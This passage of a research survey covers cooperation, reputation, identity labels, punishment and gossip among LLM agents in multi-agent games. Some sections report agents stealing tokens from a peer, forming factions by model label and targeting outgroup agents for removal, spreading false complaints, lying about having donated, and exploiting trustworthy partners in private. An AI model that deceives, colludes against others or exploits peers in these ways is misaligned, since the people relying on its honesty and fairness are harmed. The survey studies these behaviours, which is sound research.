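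In an experiment in Kampala, Uganda, Habyarimana and colleagues (2007) asked people to share money with a recipient. When the recipient couldn't see who was giving, people were equally generous to members of their own and other ethnic groups. When the recipient could see the giver, people gave substantially more to members of their own group. Wolitzky interprets this as fear of later punishment within the group rather than greater affection for it.

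### Cooperation by tag

Labels might support cooperation even among agents that remember nothing. *Evolution of Cooperation without Reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) simulated 100 simple agents, each with a tag (a number between 0 and 1) and a tolerance. An agent helped another if their tags differed by no more than the helper's tolerance. Helping lowered the helper's score by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Agents with higher scores left more copies of themselves, with occasional random changes. When each agent had three chances to help per generation, agents helped in about three-quarters of encounters.

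In *Does Similarity Breed Cooperation?*, Roberts and Sherratt (2002) objected that the rules forced agents to help others with exactly the same tag, since even an agent with zero tolerance accepts a difference of zero. When they let agents refuse to help anyone, cooperation collapsed because agents that carried the right tag but never helped did better than the rest and spread. A tag is therefore a weak basis for trust if an agent can display it without behaving like the others that carry it.

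Tags aren't always necessary for cooperation, either. In *Zones of Cooperation in Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma*, Epstein simulated agents that couldn't tell one another apart and had no memory. Each agent moved around a grid, either always cooperated or always defected, and died if it lost too much. Cooperators could still survive in clusters, because defectors that met mostly each other died out.

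### Opposing predictions for LLM agents

Most changes to names or channels could push behaviour either way.

| Change | Why cooperation might rise | Why exploitation might rise |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting names | Peers can punish or avoid a defector | Attackers can find a victim, and cheats can find whoever punished them |
| A public channel | Agents can agree on a limit and know that others have seen it | Agents can agree on a victim, though the victim may read the plan |
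| A private channel | Partners can warn each other about a cheat | Members can plan an attack without alerting the victim |
| Group labels | Agents may trust peers that share their label | Agents may give less to peers with other labels and punish them more |

The repeated-game condition suggests when the benefits of names should outweigh the harms. Agents need to have a long future together, gain something from it, and be unable to profit hugely from a single betrayal. The snats experiment did not clearly meet any of these requirements. To a player with δ = 0.8, the 1,750 tokens that agent-1 took from agent-3 would be worth about as much as receiving 440 tokens in every future round, forever. The agents never received a task that would have let them earn anything together. A self-interested player might have stolen in that environment even if every theft was certain to be traced.

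LLM agents may also depart from these predictions, partly because several can share the same weights. Two copies of one model may not choose victims independently. If each picks D 80% of the time and each of the other two agents 10% of the time, they will choose the same victim 66% of the time without communicating. The same similarity could help copies settle on a fair share without communicating. Similarity also undermines results that assume independent mistakes, since an error in one copy may appear in all of them.

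Peers can also lose the record of a defection. If they trace 60% of defections but still have the record in context only 40% of the time when it matters, the effective q is 0.24, just below the threshold at δ = 0.8. The threshold rises if punishment is brief. If peers forget a defection after two rounds and go back to cooperating, q must be at least 0.69. If they forget after one round, even certain detection is not enough to deter defection.

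LLMs learn from human writing, which includes stories about loyalty and betrayal, advice on the prisoner's dilemma and reports of the experiments described here. A model may keep a promise because people in such texts usually do, or form an alliance because the setting resembles a survival game. It may also recognise a famous game and give the textbook answer. Its behaviour could then change with the wording of the prompt even when the payoffs stay the same, so an experimenter can't assume that an agent is trying to earn points.

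## Experiments that change the identity labels agents see

People favour their own group even when an experimenter has formed it at random. LLM agents might do the same if they can see which model family each peer belongs to. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* by mixing agents from several families and changing only the labels they saw. The groups split along the labels, even when the labels were false, and became worse at reaching joint decisions.

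### Two games and four kinds of label

The researchers used groups of 9 agents from three model families, 12 from four and 25 from five. The families were Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and, in the groups of 25 only, GLM. All are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some groups had equal numbers from each family, and others had one family with more agents than any other, such as a group of 12 split into 4, 3, 3 and 2. The researchers ran each combination of game, group size, composition and labelling 50 times.

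In every round, each agent cast a vote and sent a message to two peers of its choice. In Leader Election, the agents had 20 rounds to choose a representative, who needed at least three-quarters of the votes. In Exclusion, they voted on which agent to remove. Removing an agent took about two-thirds of the votes, and the group won once it was no larger than its smallest family had been at the start. A balanced group of 12 therefore had to remove nine agents in 20 rounds. Groups of 25 had 30 rounds.

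All the agents in a group won or lost together. A leader earned nothing extra, and a removed agent lost only its part in the discussion. But according to the Leader Election prompt, the leader would speak to humans for the group and relay their orders, which a model might treat as a reward.

| Condition | How the prompt might describe an agent that runs on Qwen | How a peer might appear |
|---|---|---|
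| Unlabelled | agent_3, an agent | agent_0 |
| Labelled | agent_3, a Qwen agent | agent_0 (Gemma) |
| Mislabelled | agent_3, a Gemma agent | agent_0 (Nemotron) |
| Colours | agent_3, a teal agent | agent_0 (coral) |

In the mislabelled condition, every agent had a false family label, which its peers also saw. Each colour stood for one family in one version and covered agents from at least two families in the other. Individual names such as agent_3 stayed visible throughout, and agents always knew who had sent them a message.

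### Measuring a faction

To find out who was following whom, Del Giudice and colleagues drew an agreement graph for each run. The number on an arrow from A to B is the fraction of A's messages to B after which B's next vote matched the vote A had announced.

Suppose agents A and B have teal labels and C and D have coral ones, but A and C run on Qwen while B and D run on Gemma. Each agent sends four messages to each of the others.

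| Pair | Messages followed by a matching vote, each way | Label | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 of 4 | Same | Different |
| C and D | 3 of 4 | Same | Different |
| A and C | 1 of 4 | Different | Same |
| B and D | 1 of 4 | Different | Same |
| A and D | 1 of 4 | Different | Different |
| B and C | 1 of 4 | Different | Different |

The same-label preference ratio, which the researchers call the edge density ratio, is the average agreement between agents with the same label divided by the average between agents with different labels. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference. Here it is 0.75/0.25, or 3. Grouping the same pairs by model instead gives a ratio of 0.25/0.5, or 0.5, so these agents agreed less with peers that ran on their own model.

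Agents can prefer their own label without the group breaking into separate camps. The researchers therefore also ran an algorithm that looks for clusters of agents that agree unusually often, without using the labels. In the example it would put A with B and C with D. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) then measures how well the clusters match the labels:

AMI = (I − E)/(H − E)

I is the information that an agent's cluster gives about its label, E is the average value of I when the same labels are assigned at random, and H is the maximum possible value of I. Random assignment would give an average AMI of 0. In the example, an agent's cluster fully determines its label, so I and H are both 1 bit. A third of random assignments would match the clusters perfectly and the rest would give no information, so E is 1/3 and AMI is 1. The clusters give no information about the models, so the AMI between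 clusters and models is (0 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3), or −0.5.

Del Giudice and colleagues called a result factional only if both measures were significantly above chance across the runs.

### Clusters that followed false labels

By that standard, all 24 labelled or mislabelled experiments produced factions, and none of the 12 unlabelled ones did. The table shows the range of average AMI scores across group sizes and compositions.

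| Labels shown | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Real families | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True families | Labels | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| False families | Labels | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |
| False families | Real families | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.29 |
| Colours that mix families | Labels | 0.18 to 0.31 | 0.72 to 0.95 |

Only two experiments with false labels produced clusters that matched the real families well enough to count as factions. Both used nine agents, split into families of 4, 3 and 2. With so few agents, everyone could get a false label only if all the members of one family got the same label, so the labels partly matched the real families.

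The results with colour labels rule out the explanation that the models had learned opinions about Qwen or Gemma from their training data. In Exclusion, colours shared by agents from different model families produced even clearer clusters than false family names did.

The agents were unlikely to notice a false label. When the researchers asked the models which family they belonged to without giving them a label, the models answered correctly 28 times out of 80. When the prompt included a false label, they repeated it in 186 of 240 answers and named their true family in 26.

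An agent might still recognise its own model's writing style. To test this, the researchers calculated how predictable each peer's messages were to each model. Messages from a model's own family were slightly more predictable, by at most 0.07 nats (a unit of log-probability) per character, and this gap followed the real model regardless of the labels. The researchers then calculated how likely each model was to copy a peer's vote, given everything the agent had seen so far. Without labels, a peer's family made very little difference. With false labels, agents were more likely to copy a peer that shared their label than one that shared their model. The models' styles were therefore recognisable, but they don't explain the factions.

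The pattern also held when the researchers removed Gemma from the groups and when they gave every model the same randomness settings. It was less consistent across individual families. In balanced Exclusion groups with true labels, for example, GPT-OSS was slightly less likely to copy its own family's votes than other families'.

### The cost of a split group

The average success rate fell from 96% without labels to 81% with true labels across both games, leaving out Exclusion with 25 agents. Labelled groups also used about 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens. Results varied widely around these averages.

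| Task | Agents | Success: no labels | Success: false families | Success: true families | Rounds: no labels → true families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 96% | 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 85% | 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 95% | 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 58% | 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 |
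| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9 | 82% | 72% | 75% | 8.4 → 11.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 12 | 72% | 62% | 64% | 12.6 → 14.5 |

The number of votes a leader needs explains much of this. In a balanced group of 12, each family has three votes, but a leader needs nine. If every family backs its own candidate, nobody wins until two families switch to a third family's candidate. With nine agents, a leader needs seven votes, which requires support from all three families.

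GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions with known answers. The agents played Leader Election on each question, and the leader's answer counted as the group's. A group could fail by electing an agent with the wrong answer or by electing nobody. AMI was at most 0.05 without labels and between 0.28 and 0.40 with true labels, so factions formed even though a correct answer existed and nothing rewarded loyalty.

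One transcript shows how a label can spread a mistake. A Qwen agent had the correct answer, B, but voted for another Qwen agent that had chosen C, because "Qwen models are usually reliable". It treated the label more as a sign of reliability than of shared membership. It then received two messages from Qwen agents arguing for C and changed its own answer. The group elected the agent it had voted for and got the question wrong.

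### Combining against other agents

Exclusion comes closer to testing whether agents gang up on others, but its rules require them to vote against somebody, so a vote for removal isn't a sign of hostility. It is more useful to look at whose suggestions they followed. With true labels, agents in Exclusion were much more likely to adopt a target suggested by a peer with their own label. The same-label preference ratio was between 3.0 and 4.7, compared with 1.7 to 2.5 in Leader Election.

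Some agents also chose targets by label. In the first round of a mislabelled game, an agent told it was Nemotron considered coordinating "with other Nemotron agents" and proposed removing an agent labelled GPT. Another, told it was Gemma, wanted to cut the GPT group from three members to two while the other groups stayed at three. These are selected excerpts. AMI and the preference ratio measure who voted alike, so they can't show how often agents voted against outsiders or whether one family tended to survive at the others' expense.

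The winning condition may have encouraged this kind of thinking. In a balanced group of 12, three agents could remain, the size of one family. An agent that noticed this could easily see its own family as the natural survivors. Leader Election has no such match, and its factions were weaker.

Labels helped a few agents combine but made it harder for the whole group to do so. Removing the first agent from a group of 12 took eight votes, so a family of three couldn't remove anyone without help, and labelled groups of that size won only half their games. In snats's token experiment, a single agent could rob a peer, so a faction of three could do far more damage there than in a game where it needs five outside votes.

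### Group labels and signatures

Agents had individual names and signed messages in every condition, so these results are not evidence against signed messages. The experiment shows the effect of adding a shared group label to a system that already has names, not the effect of removing those names.

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model families from the agents while letting the coordinating software keep this information for routing and audits. The evidence supports this for tasks like theirs, where knowing the family gives an agent no useful information. If one family were better at a task, hiding its name might also hide useful information.

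The models had roughly 20 to 35 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest systems of 2026. The researchers invented both games, and no agent could profit by betraying another. In a market or a shared pool of resources, possible gains might matter more than a label, or a label might help agents decide whom to exploit. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

### Giving points to one's own group

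A simpler experiment does involve giving to one agent at another's expense. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted Tajfel's experiment with schoolboys for 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini. They cast the agents as students, randomly assigned them to two groups that existed only in the prompts, and asked each to divide points between two other students.

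Each agent awarded points to two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. In one version, column 1 gave 18 points to the first recipient and 6 to the second, and column 7 gave both 12. When both recipients came from the same group, the average choice was column 6.9. When only the first recipient belonged to the agent's own group, the average was 4.2, close to column 4, which gave the first recipient 15 points and the second 9.

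The agents couldn't give points to themselves, but the prompt reminded them that their own result depended on what others gave them. They may therefore have favoured their group because they expected its members to give them points in return, an explanation Yamagishi and Kiyonari suggested for people.

In a second condition, Wang and colleagues put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans, although no humans took part. The favouritism disappeared. The average column chosen was between 6.7 and 7.0 in all three versions of the table, about the same as when both recipients came from one group. The favouritism returned when the researchers planted text in the agents' profiles or memories suggesting that the humans weren't real.

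Wang and colleagues infer that the model has learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which applies only when it believes humans are present. This fits the results, but testing one small model can't establish how general the norm is. The content of a label can matter, since a colour was enough to divide the agents in Exclusion, while the word "human" stopped this model from favouring its own side.

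### Separating an agent's answer from a peer's

Agents can also respond to whether an answer is their own. In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, ran debates among five copies of one model, in which each copy read one other copy's answer. The standard prompt correctly labelled one answer as the agent's own and the other as another agent's. The anonymised prompt labelled both as agents' opinions and put them in random order. Neither prompt included agents' names or model families.

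The researchers looked at cases where the two answers differed. They modelled an agent as starting with some belief in each answer, then adding a weight *w* for having seen it. The difference between the chance of switching to the peer's answer and the chance of keeping its own is then

[(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (*w*<sub>peer</sub> − *w*<sub>own</sub>)] / total belief

Because the agents are copies, the difference in beliefs should average out over many questions, leaving only the extra weight an agent gives to an answer because of whose it is. Anonymising the answers should remove that extra weight too, since the agent can no longer tell whose they are.

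When answers carried identity labels, Qwen2.5-32B switched to the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements on medical questions and kept its own in 19%. When the answers were anonymised, it switched in 51% and kept its own in 49%. Across five models and four sets of questions, identity labels made agents more likely to favour the peer's answer in 18 of 20 cases. Both exceptions involved Mistral 7B, which favoured its own answers.

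Anonymity also made the same Qwen model 64% less likely to switch from a right answer to a peer's wrong one, but only 15% less likely to switch from a wrong answer to a peer's right one.

The order of the answers may account for some of the effect, because the anonymised prompt changed the order as well as the labels. The standard prompt always put the agent's own answer first and the peer's second. A fairer test would also shuffle the order in the standard prompt.

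Choi and colleagues studied deference rather than factions, and their agents gave too much weight to any peer. The agents in Del Giudice and colleagues' experiment followed some peers more than others. The two experiments suggest that agents in a mixed group could have both problems if they can see each other's model families, as the Qwen agent did when it gave up its correct answer.

### Agents told that they are playing themselves

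If agents favour their own label, telling them that a partner runs on the same model might make them more cooperative. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested this in a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, two players received 10 points each and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally. Each point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player, so the contributor lost 0.2 points and the pair gained 0.6 overall.

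GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The prompt described the opponent either as "one other AI agent" or, falsely, by the player's own model name. When both players were instructed to prioritise collective welfare, all four models contributed an average of 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round when told they were playing themselves. When both were instructed to maximise their own payoff, all four contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more.

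These effects mostly disappeared in a second version, where Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name each round, and no longer asked for reasoning. The changes ranged from −0.5 to +0.4 points with collective instructions and from −0.6 to +0.5 with selfish ones. Some were still statistically significant, but their direction was no longer consistent.

In a third version, four copies of one model played together, so the announced identity was real. The prompt either named the model or called the other players AI agents. Under collective instructions, Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more when it saw the name, and Llama 4 up to 1.5 more. Under selfish instructions, seeing the name led Qwen3 to contribute more and Llama 4 to contribute less. GPT-4o showed no significant change.

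The prompts differed in other ways that might explain these results. In the second version, whose wording the third reused, the prompt without a name described a game "against another AI" and mentioned an "opponent", while the prompt with a name described a game "with" the model and referred to "everyone". The words "with" and "everyone" could encourage cooperation on their own.

Long and Teplica also had no condition that named a different model, so their results can't show whether the models reacted to recognising themselves or just to seeing a specific name. A model can't recognise itself by name unless it knows its own name, and the smaller models that Del Giudice and colleagues questioned usually didn't know theirs.

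### Coordinating with copies and with other models

Even agents with identical goals can fail to work together if they expect different things of each other. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies this with games in which partners share every reward but can't agree on a plan beforehand. The main tests paired either two copies of the same model or two different models, without naming the partner's model.

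In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can give up 5 points to remove the wall, which guarantees a total of 5. She can also switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, but Bob doesn't know whether "on" means cat or dog. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

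Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat, so two copies of it interpreted the signal the same way. When it played GPT-5.2, Gemini turned on the light for a cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Each described its own reading as the usual or natural one. Pairs of different models generally scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed.

Coordination got worse when Hayler and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that the partner was "an identical instance of yourself", although the previous result seems to suggest that agents should be told when they are facing a copy. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of cases, but with the added sentence it did so in about 5%. The rest of the time it turned on the light whichever animal it saw. A light that doesn't depend on the animal carries no information about it, so a Bob who guesses will earn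 nothing on average. When two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, saw a dog, the rate at which they removed the wall fell from more than 95% to around 50%.

The agents behaved as if a copy would find the same signal obvious, but they had no consistent view of which signal was obvious. The decision-theoretic argument for cooperating with a near-copy assumes that both will choose alike. That wasn't enough here, because the players had different roles and different information. They needed to agree on what each signal meant, and announcing a shared identity made them less likely to take the safe option, which didn't require that agreement.

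Another of the games suggests why family labels might disrupt an election even without favouritism. Two players had to choose the same lever. One lever paid slightly more than the others, at 1.01 points, and a big red arrow pointed to a different one. Either feature could have been a focal point, but the models disagreed about which to follow and often chose different levers. Del Giudice and colleagues' labels may have had a similar effect in Leader Election by giving each family its own obvious candidate. Agents looking for any agreement could then split by label without caring which family won, although some of their messages show concern for their own family's influence.

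More capable models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. When the prompt told agents to avoid any signal whose meaning could just as well be reversed, they consistently removed the wall and collected their 5 points, whichever model they were paired with.

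## Experiments with lasting names, reputation and punishment

Agents seem to rely less on group labels when a lasting name links a peer to its past conduct. According to *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents copy the behaviour they have observed and use group labels to extend it to strangers, but an individual's reputation overrides the label if the model can keep track of that reputation. When scripted histories showed equal treatment of both groups, favouritism was close to zero. When the histories showed agents favouring the other group, all fifteen models did the same.

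It is harder to establish whether reputation also protects cooperative agents from exploitation. Most experiments change what agents learn about a peer but not the names themselves.

### One round of a donor game

In a donor game, one agent decides how much to give to another that can never repay it. A selfish agent has a reason to give only if others will hear about the gift and treat the donor better later. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early version with groups of 12 agents. Each agent started with 10 units, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave.

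In the paper's sample prompt, the donor, agent 2_4, sees that it is round 4, that it has 74 units and that its partner, 1_3, has 56. The prompt also lists earlier donations: 1_3 gave 60% of its resources to 1_2 in round 3, 1_2 gave 50% to 1_10 in round 2, and 1_10 gave 50% to 1_11 in round 1. Finally, it includes the strategy that 2_4 wrote before the game, which was to start with a moderate donation and then give more to generous partners and less to untrustworthy ones.

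Suppose 2_4 gives half, or 37 units. It keeps 37, and 1_3 receives 74 and now has 130. In round 5 the roles switch and 2_4 meets a new donor, who sees that 2_4 gave 50% to 1_3, that 1_3 had given 60% to 1_2, and that 1_2 had given 50% to 1_10. The record no longer includes the gift from round 1. If 2_4 had given nothing, the new donor would see the refusal and also that 1_3 had been generous, so the refusal was undeserved. Without the entry about 1_3's gift, a donor couldn't tell a miser from an agent that had refused to help one.

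The record shows a donor only the recipient's latest gift, so one generous act replaces an earlier stingy one. No two agents meet twice in a game, so the prompt could call 1_3 "your partner" and convey almost the same information. Compiling the record requires a lasting identifier, but the agents don't need to see it.

After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived, and new agents read their strategies before writing their own. Over ten such generations, donations grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, but did not grow reliably among Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents. The first generation of Claude agents gave an average of 50% to 54% in the three successful runs, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record attached to each name to one entry, cooperation grew less among Claude agents, and Gemini's modest gains disappeared.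 They did not test the effect of changing the names themselves.

### A group in which nobody can be recognised

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite case, in which agents can't link a partner to anything it did in earlier matches. Five agents played the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the earlier calculations. In each episode, all ten pairs played a match of exactly ten rounds. An agent saw the moves so far in its current match and some anonymous information about earlier episodes. Jung and colleagues describe that information as totals, but their prompt template lists past matches move by move, without names.

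Each group of five agents had zero, two or five "resilient cooperators", which were instructed to forgive occasional defections and not to betray their partner in the final rounds. The researchers measured how often the uninstructed agents cooperated and in which round each agent first defected, counting a match without defection as round 11. The table shows how the uninstructed agents' behavior changed when the group had two resilient cooperators instead of none.

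| Model | Type | Cooperation (percentage points) | First defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +14.2 | 1.3 rounds later |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | Reasoning | +11.8 | 0.5 rounds later |
| Olmo-3-7B | Reasoning | +0.9 | No clear change |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | −11.5 | No clear change |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction-tuned | −8.9 | 2.9 rounds earlier |

So two dependable members can improve the behaviour of others that can't recognise them, at least with some models. They may do so just by being good partners. An uninstructed agent in the mixed group played half its matches against resilient cooperators and could see their moves during play, so it could respond to them without any information about the wider group. The Llama and Gemma agents cooperated less in the mixed group, perhaps because forgiving partners are easy to exploit.

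Even the resilient cooperators cooperated less in mixed groups than in groups made up entirely of their own kind, by 3.5 to 23.5 percentage points depending on the model. People in such games often cooperate until near the end and then defect, but these agents often switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting, so the round of first defection is less informative for them than it would be for people.

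Jung and colleagues did not run a version of the group game with names, so their results can't show how anonymity affected cooperation. A separate test with the same five models comes closer. Each agent played a single round against a stranger with a public score from −5 to +5 and a matching list of recent moves. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high scorers than with low scorers, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. Again, this effect did not require names. Telling agents that their own choice would be recorded publicly raised cooperation by 12 points among reasoning models and 4 points among instruction-tuned models.

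A good record also carried a small risk, because reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with a perfect +5 than against those with +4 when their own choice was private. Jung and colleagues interpret this as a tendency for models to exploit highly trustworthy partners when doing so won't affect their own reputation.

### Later models and longer records

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reputation with other ways of supporting cooperation. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. They told each model to maximise its own points. In the table, 0% is the result if everyone defects and 100% is the result if everyone cooperates.

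| Arrangement | What a player can rely on | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| One game | Nothing | 7% |
| New partner every round | The partner's own recent moves | 32% |
| New partner every round | The same, plus the moves of the partner's past partners | 23% |
| Same partner every round | Their recent moves together | 59% |
| Mediator | A third party that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% |
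| Contract | Payments that depend on each player's move | 80% |

A visible record helped, but much less than meeting the same partner again. The extra information that seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the donor game brought no benefit here. The gap between 32% and 23% is too small to show that the extra information did harm, since the margins of error are about 14 and 10 points.

In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when the game was less likely to continue, the reverse of what the repeated-game condition predicts. The models rarely explained their moves as reciprocity and more often mentioned uncertainty about what other players would do. They could apparently read a player's record without seeing it as a reason to reward that player, so later models don't simply do better at the task GPT-4o failed in 2024.

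Contracts did best, and they don't depend on anyone remembering anything. An environment that can enforce payments may therefore have less need for reputation.

### Gossip and slander

In all these experiments the software wrote the record, so it was always true. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the agents wrote it. In their donation game, no pair met twice and only the recipient saw what the donor did. In the gossip condition, the recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The researchers varied whether gossip circulated but did not vary identities. Gossip still depends on lasting names, because a complaint is useful only if a reader can tell whom to avoid.

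Without gossip, six of eight models never donated in the open-ended version of the game, while GPT-4o mini donated 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With gossip, the rates ranged from 60% for Gemini to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. Most reasoning models still refused to donate when the game had a known last round, as theory predicts for selfish players. Gossip worked because any agent that read it might later have the chance to refuse to help the defector. A whistleblower with no power to punish can't count on its readers having that chance.

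Zhu and colleagues then added two attackers that never donated, praised each other and spread false complaints about everyone else. With most models, the attackers still earned less than the ordinary agents, which compared public reports with their own experience, discounted the false complaints and gave less to agents that had repeatedly refused them. In another version, donors could post false reports about themselves. The strongest reasoning models stayed cooperative and honest, while some weaker ones defected but claimed to have donated, and earned less.

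This addresses the worry about false gossip, but the attackers were easy to catch because they never helped anyone. Every agent that was due to receive help from an attacker got direct evidence against it. An attacker that donated reliably and lied about a single rival would be much harder to expose, and the rival might never meet most of the agents that had read the lie. The attackers also didn't impersonate anyone.

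The form of the gossip also affected cooperation. When the researchers replaced messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless they told agents which number was good. Even then, several models cooperated less than with full messages, which, unlike a single digit, can explain why a donor refused.

### Paying to punish

Fining a defector lowers the punisher's own payoff, while refusing to help one does not, so agents may leave fining to others. Those that do impose fines may also face revenge.

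*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran with people. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then each decided how many of 20 tokens to put into their group's common project. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to reduce a peer's tokens by three or increase them by one.

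People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. Every LLM rewarded more than it punished, with 0 to 0.88 punishments per reward. Llama-3.3-70B nevertheless contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people's 18.3, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. A reward in this game only moves a token from one agent to another, so a gain to the group from rewards can't be why the Llama agents cooperated. Their explanations suggest they favoured the common project from the start.

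The researchers reshuffled the agents' identifiers every round. Agents could see who had contributed what in the current round but couldn't track a peer from one round to the next. This made lasting reputations impossible and protected punishers from later revenge. Since every run reshuffled identifiers, the experiment can't show which effect mattered more. Keeping identifiers fixed in half the runs would have tested this directly.

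Other results show little sign of revenge. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12. This measures whether punished agents punish more in general, so it could miss a few that single out the peer who fined them. Punishment also lowered the agents' final-round contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, whereas it raised people's by about 12. Agents that contributed more were punished more, so being identifiable could harm cooperators even without revenge.

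Vallinder and Hughes found a similar risk when they let donors spend some of their own wealth to destroy twice that amount of a recipient's. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew richer on average with the option available, but they used it in only about one encounter in 1,700. Either the threat of punishment was enough to produce the gain, or the difference came from the large variation between runs.

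Being seen to punish can also help the punisher. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), 64.8% of agents paid to punish a selfish act when others could see their decision, compared with 48.9% otherwise. The simulation builds on a human study in which people trusted punishers with more money, and punishers were in fact more trustworthy. Visibility could therefore encourage punishment by making it a sign of good character. The rates depend on the personalities the researchers wrote for the agents, since every agent punished when they had no distinct personalities.

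*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) varied what agents could see after a punishment. Five agents contributed to a common project under an elected manager, who alone could reward or punish. In the open version, everyone saw whom the manager had punished and why, while in the anonymous version the target saw only that it had lost tokens. The rate of broken promises rose from 0% in the open version to 2.0% in the anonymous version for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0% to 2.4% for GPT-4o and from 0% to 4.3% for Grok 3. DeepSeek V3 stayed at 0%, and Qwen Plus broke about 21% of its promises in both.

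These changes are small and come from five trials per condition, with no estimate of the variation between trials. The targets could also guess who had punished them, since only the manager could punish. The anonymous version mainly removed the explanation and kept other agents from seeing the punishment, so the result is better evidence for explaining punishment and making it public than for naming the punisher.

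### Leaders whom the group can replace

A group can avoid the problem of who should bear the burden of punishing by electing a leader to watch the other members. The leader then needs a reputation of its own so that voters have something to judge it by.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested elected leadership in groups of 8 or 20 agents that shared a common pool for up to six cycles. In each cycle, candidates proposed policies, the group voted for a leader, and everyone harvested in private. Only the leader saw how much each agent had taken, and it reported to the group before a discussion. Groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total and survived 128.6% longer than groups without leaders.

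Elections may not fully explain why groups with elected leaders harvested more than groups without leaders. Groups without leaders consisted entirely of neutral agents, while each elected group included four candidates with instructions about how much to value others' rewards. Many of these candidates cared about the group and harvested little themselves. Among GPT-4o agents told to be truthful, elected groups harvested 179 units on average and groups without leaders 118. Groups with a permanent leader who valued both its own and others' rewards harvested 221, and their harvests were more equal than those of elected groups. Groups with a permanent competitive leader harvested only 101. Elections seem most useful for protecting against a bad leader, since voters usually rejected competitive candidates.

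Voters replaced managers far less often in Seyedin and colleagues' game. Groups whose agents all ran on the same model never replaced their first manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. Voters who opposed the incumbent split their votes among several challengers, so the incumbent won with a minority of the vote. Even when voters know that a manager has led poorly, they can't use their votes to punish that manager if they don't agree on a replacement.

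*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let agents write and vote on rules that the software then enforced. This raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when the resource was plentiful. The advantage disappeared when harvests alone couldn't keep every agent alive.

None of these leadership comparisons changed the names agents saw, but another comparison by Seyedin and colleagues did. In mixed groups, they replaced labels such as "Agent 1" with "Agent 1 (Claude)" and found no change in behaviour. This seems to conflict with the factions that Del Giudice and colleagues observed, but mixed groups with numbered agents already cooperated in 99% to 100% of cases, which left almost no room for improvement. The measure also counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, so it could have missed a fall in generosity.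 The agents kept their numbers throughout, so this comparison also tested group labels rather than lasting names.

### Starting again under a new name

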